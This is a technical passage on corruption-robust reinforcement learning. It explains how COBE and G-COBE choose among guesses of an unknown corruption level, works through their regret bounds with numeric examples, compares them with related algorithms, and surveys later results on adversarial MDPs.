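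The algorithm also adds a term of order C_P/n(s, a) to the confidence widths for the transitions, much as a bandit algorithm widens its intervals when the corruption is known. It uses a log barrier as the penalty because the noise under the Shannon entropy could also become very large when u(s) is too small.

### Regret of order √T + C_P

With known C_P, the regret is at most of order

HS√(AT) + HS⁴A × (1 + C_P),

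leaving out logarithms. The bound does not contain C_R, so the adversary can choose the rewards freely. If T is a million, C_P is 10 and C_R is 500,000, the order without S, A and H is 1,010. The corresponding bound of Wei and colleagues is about 501,000, because it includes C_R. For clean regret, both results give √T + C_P + C_R.

The factor HS⁴A is large. It is 324 for the machine, so C_P = 100 adds 32,400 to the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. If C_P is of order T, the bound is no better than the largest possible regret. The lower bound for arbitrary transitions makes this unavoidable unless T is exponential in H.

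A second algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing C_P. It selects among learners that assume different values of C_P.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues also prove a gap-dependent bound, but this one does require C_P. Leaving out factors of S, A and H in the last term, the regret is of order

min{√T, U + √(U × C_R)} + C_P,

where U is H³S²A log²T / gap_min + H²SA Σ log²T / gap(s, a). The learner needs neither the gaps nor C_R. Selecting among guesses of C_P would itself add order √T, which would cancel the benefit of large gaps. Whether a learner can achieve the gap-dependent bound without knowing C_P remains open.

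This version replaces the subtracted term H × B(s, a) with optimistic transitions. It lowers the estimated probability of each next state by its confidence width and assigns the remaining probability to ending the episode immediately, which prevents further losses. With the widths from the earlier example, a repair leads to a sound machine with probability 0.57 and a worn one with probability 0.06, and ends the episode with probability 0.36. This still underestimates the loss of every policy, but by less than the subtracted term does. It also reduces U for uncorrupted transitions. In the machine example, U is about 176,000, compared with 1,150,000 for the 2021 algorithm.

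### Computation per episode

In a process with ten steps, ten states at each step and two actions, S is 100 when states are counted across all steps. Before every episode, the occupancy methods of 2020 and 2021 solve a convex optimization problem with SA = 200 unknowns and on the order of H + SA linear constraints. Jin and Luo note that solving it to an accuracy of order 1/T is enough.

The algorithm of Jin, Rouyer and colleagues for known C_P searches over plausible transitions as well as policies, so it has one unknown for every combination of state, action and next state, or about 1,800 in this example. Their gap-dependent version fixes the transitions within each epoch, which brings the number of unknowns back to 200.

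Policy optimization instead solves 100 small problems, each with two probabilities. With the Tsallis penalty, each problem requires searching for a single number x, as in Tsallis-INF. Computing the bonuses takes a few backward passes of roughly 2,000 operations each, similar to those of UCBVI. If the transitions are unknown, the learner must also find the largest plausible probability of reaching each state. This takes a separate pass for each of the 100 states, or about 200,000 operations per episode. The occupancy methods for unknown transitions need the same calculation.

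## Choosing among guesses of the corruption level

UCBVI with a larger bonus has regret of order √T + C under corrupted rewards and transitions, but it requires C as an input. SUPERVISED.C and BARBAR-RL don't need C, but their regret bounds include a C² term and become useless once C reaches about √T. Wei and colleagues achieved √T + C for unknown C. Their method runs several copies of an algorithm for known corruption, each with a different guess of C, and drops the lowest guess when its copy collects too little reward compared with another.

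### Drawing a base algorithm

The building block is called BASIC ("Base Algorithms run Simultaneously with mIs-specification Check"). Its base algorithms assume that C is at most 2^k, 2^(k+1), 2^(k+2) and so on, up to the largest total that the adversary could reach. In each round, BASIC draws the algorithm with guess 2^i with a fixed probability α_i, which never increases with i. Only the drawn algorithm chooses the action and learns from the result.

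This is sub-sampling again. Against a weak adversary, base algorithm i meets at most α_i C of the corruption on average. If its guess is right, it therefore doesn't have to allow for 2^i, but only for

θ_i = 1.25 × α_i 2^i + 21 c_max Λ,

where Λ is log(T/δ) and c_max is the largest possible corruption in one round. For bandits c_max is 1, and for Markov decision processes it is 2H in the measure of Wei and colleagues. The factor 1.25 and the second term cover unlucky draws.

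Each base algorithm must have a bound F(n, θ) on its regret after n rounds in which it is run, which holds as long as the corruption in those rounds is at most θ. For UCB with wider confidence intervals, F is of order √(Kn) + Kθ.

### The comparison test

Let N_i be the number of rounds that base algorithm i has played and X_i its total reward in them. Dividing X_i by α_i scales this reward up to all t rounds so far. After every round, BASIC looks at each pair of base algorithms i < j and stops if

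X_i/α_i + F(N_i, θ_i)/α_i < X_j/α_j − 8 × [√(tΛ/α_j) + (Λ + θ_j)/α_j].

The left side adds the maximum regret allowed by the lower guess's guarantee to that guess's reward. The right side subtracts the most that chance and corruption could have added to the higher guess's reward.

In the ten-arm example, the guesses are 512, 1,024 and so on, and the sampling probabilities are about 1/2, 1/4 and so on. To keep the numbers small, we set the logarithms and constants in the test to 1, so that every base algorithm allows for θ = 256 and F(n, θ) is √(10n) + 10θ. Suppose early false rewards have made the algorithm with guess 512 stop playing the best arm, and it now plays only arms with mean 0.4. The algorithm with guess 1,024 lost 2,000 while exploring and now plays only the best arm, with mean 0.5.

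| | Round 100,000 | Round 168,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 512: rounds played | 50,000 | 84,000 |
| Guess 512: reward, scaled up | 40,000 | 67,200 |
| Guess 512: permitted regret, scaled up | 6,534 | 6,953 |
| Left side of the test | 46,534 | 74,153 |
| Guess 1,024: rounds played | 25,000 | 42,000 |
| Guess 1,024: reward, scaled up | 42,000 | 76,000 |
| Guess 1,024: deduction | 1,656 | 1,844 |
| Right side of the test | 40,344 | 74,156 |

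The left side first falls below the right at round 168,000, and BASIC stops. By then the lower guess has led to a loss of 8,400 in reward.

With the published constants, which are much larger, the allowances in this comparison total about 110,000 after a million rounds. The two scaled rewards can differ by at most about 100,000, so the test could never reject the guess of 512 in a run of this length. Over ten million rounds, the maximum difference is ten times as large but the allowances are only about three times as large, so the test could reject the guess.

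### Why a correct guess survives

Suppose C is at most 2^k, so that every guess is high enough. Let Y be the total reward that the best policy would have earned over all t rounds. (For a bandit, a policy is an arm.) With high probability, every base algorithm satisfies two inequalities:

- X_i/α_i ≥ Y − F(N_i, θ_i)/α_i − 2√(tΛ/α_i) − Λ/α_i, because its regret is within the limit and its rounds are a random sample of all rounds.
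- X_j/α_j ≤ Y + 5√(tΛ/α_j) + (7Λ + 2θ_j)/α_j, because no policy has a higher mean than the best one before corruption. Only chance and false rewards can push the total above Y.

Combining these and using α_j ≤ α_i shows that the left side of the test can fall short of X_j/α_j by at most 7√(tΛ/α_j) + (8Λ + 2θ_j)/α_j. The test allows a shortfall with a coefficient of 8 on each term, so it does not stop the run.

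A rejection is therefore evidence only that C is above 2^k, even if the pair that failed the test had much higher guesses. So the learner drops just the lowest guess.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Now suppose that some guesses are too low, and let 2^m be the lowest correct one. Base algorithm m keeps its guarantee. As long as BASIC continues, the scaled reward of every lower guess stays within the test's allowances of X_m/α_m, which is itself close to Y. Multiplying by α_i turns this into a limit on the actual loss of base algorithm i. The probabilities α_i add up to at most 1, so all the wrong guesses together add at most about

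√(t/α_m) + F(N_m, θ_m)/α_m

to the regret, apart from logarithms and their own permitted regret. This holds even though nothing is known about how the adversary misled them. The price is the division by α_m, which is large if the lowest correct guess gets few rounds.

### Balancing regret from a guess of √T

COBE ("COrruption-robustness through Balancing and Elimination") runs BASIC and, after each rejection, restarts it without the lowest guess. If k is the index of the lowest remaining guess, each higher guess i has sampling probability 2^(k−i−1), and guess k has the remaining probability, which is slightly more than one half.

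These probabilities follow the principle of regret balancing. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020) showed in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* that a learner can come close to the best of several base algorithms by playing them so that their estimated regrets stay of the same order. In COBE, α_i 2^i is about 2^(k−1) for every guess. Each base algorithm therefore allows for about the same corruption and incurs about the same regret for it, because more cautious algorithms are played less often. Earlier forms of regret balancing mostly chose the base algorithm deterministically, so each algorithm had to allow for all of its guessed corruption. Choosing at random reduces this to a fraction α_i of the guess.

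COBE's starting guess, 2^k, is of order √T, which keeps the total of order √T + C if K and all logarithms are left out. In that case, F(n, θ) = √n + θ. If the lowest correct guess 2^m is above the starting guess, it is less than 2C, so θ_m/α_m is of order C. The other term, √(T/α_m), is of order √(TC/2^k). For a million rounds and C = 10,000, √(TC/2^k) is 100,000 with a starting guess of 1 and about 3,200 with a starting guess of 1,000. In general, a starting guess of order √T makes this term of order √(√T × C), which is at most (√T + C)/2.

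As with known corruption, allowing for √T of corruption keeps the worst-case rate but rules out logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data. The restarts add only a logarithmic factor, because few guesses are too low and, with high probability, COBE never rejects one that is high enough.

### UCBVI as the base algorithm

For a Markov decision process, Wei and colleagues use Robust UCBVI, the version with the larger bonus. Apart from logarithms and factors of H, COBE keeps its regret of order

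√(SAT) + S²A + SAC

without knowing C. BASIC itself never examines transitions. It compares only total rewards, and C limits how far corruption can shift these on average, whether the adversary changed rewards, transitions or both. The base algorithm does the rest through its bonus.

The next table compares the order of the bound with that of SUPERVISED.C for ten states, two actions and a million episodes, omitting logarithms and factors of H. The two bounds use different measures of C, but for fully corrupted episodes these measures differ only by factors that the table omits. Rewards are scaled so that regret cannot exceed a million.

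| C | COBE with Robust UCBVI | SUPERVISED.C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,900 | 48,700 |
| 100 | 6,700 | 667,000 |
| 1,000 | 24,700 | 24.7 million |
| 10,000 | 204,700 | 2 billion |

COBE's bound is still informative at C = 10,000, which is ten times √T. The bound multiplies C by SA, a factor that comes from Robust UCBVI. In a bandit, the corresponding factor would be K, and BARBAT avoids it.

### Why C no longer multiplies the regret

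The race between layers also uses sub-sampling, but its regret has C as a multiplicative factor. The difference comes from how often the reliable learner plays and what the other learners must learn from it.

Each layer in the race tolerates only a logarithmic amount of corruption in the rounds it plays, so the layer that can withstand a total corruption of C = 10,000 plays about once in 16,384 rounds. Each base algorithm in COBE tolerates corruption of about √T, so it can play more often. Over a million rounds with a starting guess of 1,024, the base algorithm with guess 16,384 plays once in 32 rounds.

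Under global elimination, the faster layers must also wait for the reliable layer to eliminate each arm. COBE directly limits the total loss of a misled base algorithm, whichever actions caused it, and then discards that algorithm's guess of the corruption level. It never passes on decisions about individual arms or actions.

### A candidate policy and a learner barred from it

Wei and colleagues built a second algorithm, G-COBE, to get smaller regret when the best policy is clearly better than the rest. Using base algorithms with gap-dependent bounds is not enough, because comparing them adds regret of order √T, which Pacchiano and colleagues have shown model selection cannot avoid in general. When two learners both converge to the best policy, their rewards become hard to tell apart, and the comparison keeps adding regret.

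G-COBE therefore compares one fixed policy with a learner that may not use it. If the fixed policy is the best one, the other learner loses at least the policy gap Δ in every episode it plays, so a difference remains to be found. The algorithm starts with a small guess 2^k instead of one of order √T, and repeats two phases:

1. It runs BASIC for L episodes, where L is of order (2^k)². If BASIC rejects the guess, the guess doubles. Otherwise the policy that the lowest-guess base algorithm followed most often becomes the candidate.
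2. It runs TwoModelSelect, which mostly follows the candidate and sometimes hands an episode to the barred learner. If the candidate fails to keep a clear lead, the guess doubles and the algorithm returns to phase 1.

Once L would exceed T, G-COBE falls back on ordinary COBE for the remaining episodes.

Once 2^k is large compared with 1/Δ + C, the candidate is the best policy with high probability. Every episode with a wrong policy adds at least Δ to the regret, so the base algorithm's regret bound also limits the number of such episodes. In the proof, ignoring factors of S, A and H, at most 3 × 2^k/Δ of at least 11 × 2^k/Δ episodes use a wrong policy, so the best policy has a clear majority. The pseudocode refers to COBE's sampling probabilities, but the proof uses different ones. The proof's probabilities give higher guesses a share of order (√L + 2^k)/2^i, capped so that the lowest guess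 gets at least half of the episodes.

The barred learner is COBE on a modified process. An extra first step lets it choose among copies of the original process, and each copy forbids the candidate's action in one state. Any policy that differs from the candidate somewhere is allowed in at least one copy. For the two-step machine, with the same state at different steps counted separately, there are three copies:

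| Action forbidden in the copy | Best expected reward left |
|---|---|
| Repairing the worn machine at step 1 | 0.4 |
| Running a worn machine at step 2 | 0.75 |
| Running a sound machine at step 2 | 0.4 |

The barred learner can earn at most 0.75, while the best policy earns 0.8. The difference of 0.05 is the policy gap. The copies share their data, so using them doesn't make the COBE bound grow faster with S and A.

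### How TwoModelSelect limits the testing

TwoModelSelect keeps an estimate g of the candidate's lead per episode and works in epochs. Leaving out constants, the first epoch lasts 1/g² episodes, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before plus another 1/g². The probability of handing an episode to the barred learner falls accordingly. For g = 0.1:

| Epoch | Episodes | Probability of the barred learner | Expected test episodes |
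|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 2 | 300 | 1/6 | 50 |
| 3 | 700 | 1/14 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1/30 | 50 |

The number of test episodes per epoch stays at 1/(2g²), as when a bandit learner tests an arm with gap g, and the number of epochs grows only as a power of log T. The algorithm multiplies g by 1.25 if the estimated lead is much larger than g, which reduces the number of tests needed, and divides g by 1.25 if the lead is well below g. It gives up the candidate when g falls below its starting value, which is of order 1/√L, or when the number of epochs exceeds 3 log²T.

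A wrong candidate leaves the best policy available to the barred learner, so the supposed lead shrinks or reverses. Wei and colleagues prove that this phase costs at most order √L + C whether the candidate is right or wrong. They also prove that it lasts until the end of the run if the candidate is right and √L is large compared with 1/Δ + C. Because √L grows with the guess, which doubles each time, the last few repetitions dominate the sum. The regret of G-COBE is therefore of order

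min{1/Δ, √T} + C,

or, with S and A included, min{S²A/Δ, √(S²AT)} + S²A + SAC, up to factors of H and logarithms.

The definition of L contains a constant with a factor of 10,000. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, this constant is about 3 billion, even if the limit for Robust UCBVI has no hidden factors of its own. In that case, the proof gives no useful guarantee for runs with fewer episodes than that.

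### Two conditions on the process

The gap-dependent bound needs every episode to start in the same state, or in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. COBE itself allows the starting state to vary arbitrarily.

It also needs a single best policy. If policies tie for best, Δ is zero for G-COBE and its bound returns to √T + C, though ties do not weaken the bound for BARBAR-RL. Ties arise easily because a policy specifies an action for every state, even those it never visits. If the best policy never visits some state with two or more actions, changing its action there gives another policy of equal value. In the combination lock, for example, the best policy never enters the dead end, so the lock has many best policies.

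### A rare state that hides the policy gap

Even with a unique best policy, 1/Δ can be far larger than the gap complexity G. One example is a process with two steps and two actions. Every episode begins in the same state. The learner then moves to a rare state with probability 1/10,000 and to a common state otherwise, whichever action it takes. In each of the three states, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0.

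Every wrong action has a gap of 1, so none is hard to recognize. With H = 2, three wrong state-action pairs and three right ones, G is 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 18. The best policy earns 2. The second best makes a mistake only in the rare state and earns 1.9999, so the policy gap is 0.0001 and 1/Δ is 10,000. Making the rare state ten times rarer multiplies 1/Δ by ten and leaves G at 18.

Over a million episodes √T is 1,000, so the policy gap does not improve G-COBE's bound. G-COBE would need on the order of 100 million episodes to confirm that its candidate leads the barred learner by 0.0001 per episode. Yet the decision hardly affects the total reward, because the learner reaches the rare state about 100 times in the whole run and would lose only about 100 in reward by always choosing wrongly there. G-COBE has to identify the complete best policy, whereas G measures only the difficulty of each decision.

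### Computation per episode

COBE needs only one backward pass per episode, because only the base algorithm that BASIC has drawn must plan. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, a pass takes about 2,000 operations. For a million episodes, the guesses range from 256 to about 34 million, so there are 18 base algorithms and at most 153 pairs to compare after each episode. Each base algorithm stores its own transition counts, so COBE uses about 18 times as much memory as UCBVI.

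G-COBE needs more computation when the barred learner plays. A direct implementation makes a backward pass for each copy of the process, which in this example means up to 100 passes, or 200,000 operations. While the candidate plays, the learner only looks up actions.

### Arbitrary rewards and later work

BASIC's test assumes that no learner can beat the best policy by much. This assumption fails if the adversary can choose all the rewards. For example, one arm could be best in the first half of the run and another in the second, and a base algorithm that switched at the right time would earn far more than either arm alone. The test could then reject a correct guess. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extended regret balancing to adversarial rewards in bandits. Its method still draws base algorithms at random, but updates all of them after each round with rewards divided by the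 sampling probability.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues used a different method to obtain their bound of √T + C_P with arbitrary rewards. An FTRL-type algorithm adjusts the sampling probabilities during the run, so a base algorithm may receive observations from half of the rounds at one time and a hundredth at another. Their procedure, STABILISE, replaces each base algorithm with about log₂T copies, one for each range of probabilities. If the current probability is 0.3, the round goes to the copy for the range from 1/4 to 1/2. Any observation is then passed to that copy with probability 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. The copy therefore receives observations from a quarter of its rounds on average, and it allows for corruption in proportion. Any algorithm for known corruption can serve as the base if it has a suitable regret bound.

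*A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023) also builds on this kind of selection method. For tabular Markov decision processes with corrupted random rewards, its regret bound is of order U + √(UC) + S⁵A², up to logarithmic factors, where U = H²S²A log T / Δ. The last term is 400,000 for ten states and two actions.

COBE has also been used beyond the tabular case. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) combines it with a new base algorithm for processes with many states. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the regret is of order d^(3/2) H√T + dHC. The bound of Wei and colleagues for this setting also keeps C in a separate term from √T, but it has d^(9/2) instead of d^(3/2) and d⁴ instead of d, and its base algorithm is not computationally efficient.

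No one appears to have improved on the √T + C rate for tabular MDPs. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, still credit it to Wei and colleagues. They also point out that any bound that grows with total corruption is useless if the adversary controls the transitions at just one step of every episode, because C is then of order T.

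Their own algorithms require the adversarial steps as input. When these steps are consecutive and there are n of them, the regret is of order H√(T(SA)^(n+1)), which is exponential in n but not in the episode length H. With ten states (S), two actions (A), ten steps per episode, a million episodes (T) and one adversarial step, this expression equals 200,000, while the largest possible regret is 10 million. Another version works without this input, but its regret grows like T^(2/3).

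No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to replace 1/Δ with action gaps when the transitions are corrupted by an unknown amount, or to remove the factor SA in front of C. The June 2026 bound of Li and colleagues uses action gaps but requires fixed transitions, and the gap-dependent bound of Jin, Rouyer and colleagues requires knowing C_P. There also seem to be no published experiments with COBE or G-COBE, so it is unknown how they behave with smaller constants than the proofs require.
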